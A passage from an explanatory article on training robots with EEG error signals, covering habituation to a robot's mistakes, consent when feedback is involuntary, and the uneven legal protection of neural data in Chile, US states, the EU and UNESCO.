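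This would work badly for the clumsy robot because its spills no longer surprise anyone. The robot would also have to ask about a random sample of the moves that evoked no response. These questions bring back some of the effort and interruption that brain signals were supposed to remove, and people can still answer only about what they have noticed.

### Consent and neural data

Someone wearing an EEG cap cannot withhold a reaction as easily as they could decline to press a button; they would have to remove the cap or look away. Poole and Lee note that people can give this feedback automatically and even unconsciously, so someone who agrees to wear the cap has not necessarily agreed to each evaluation. The recordings may also reveal more than the robot needs. De Visser and colleagues, for example, propose using the same response to measure trust without asking people about it. Legal protection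 is uneven. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it. In 2024, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive data covered by their privacy laws, but Colorado's amendment applies only to data used to identify people, which a robot's reward signal usually is not. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but it is unclear whether an error response counts as an emotion. UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025.
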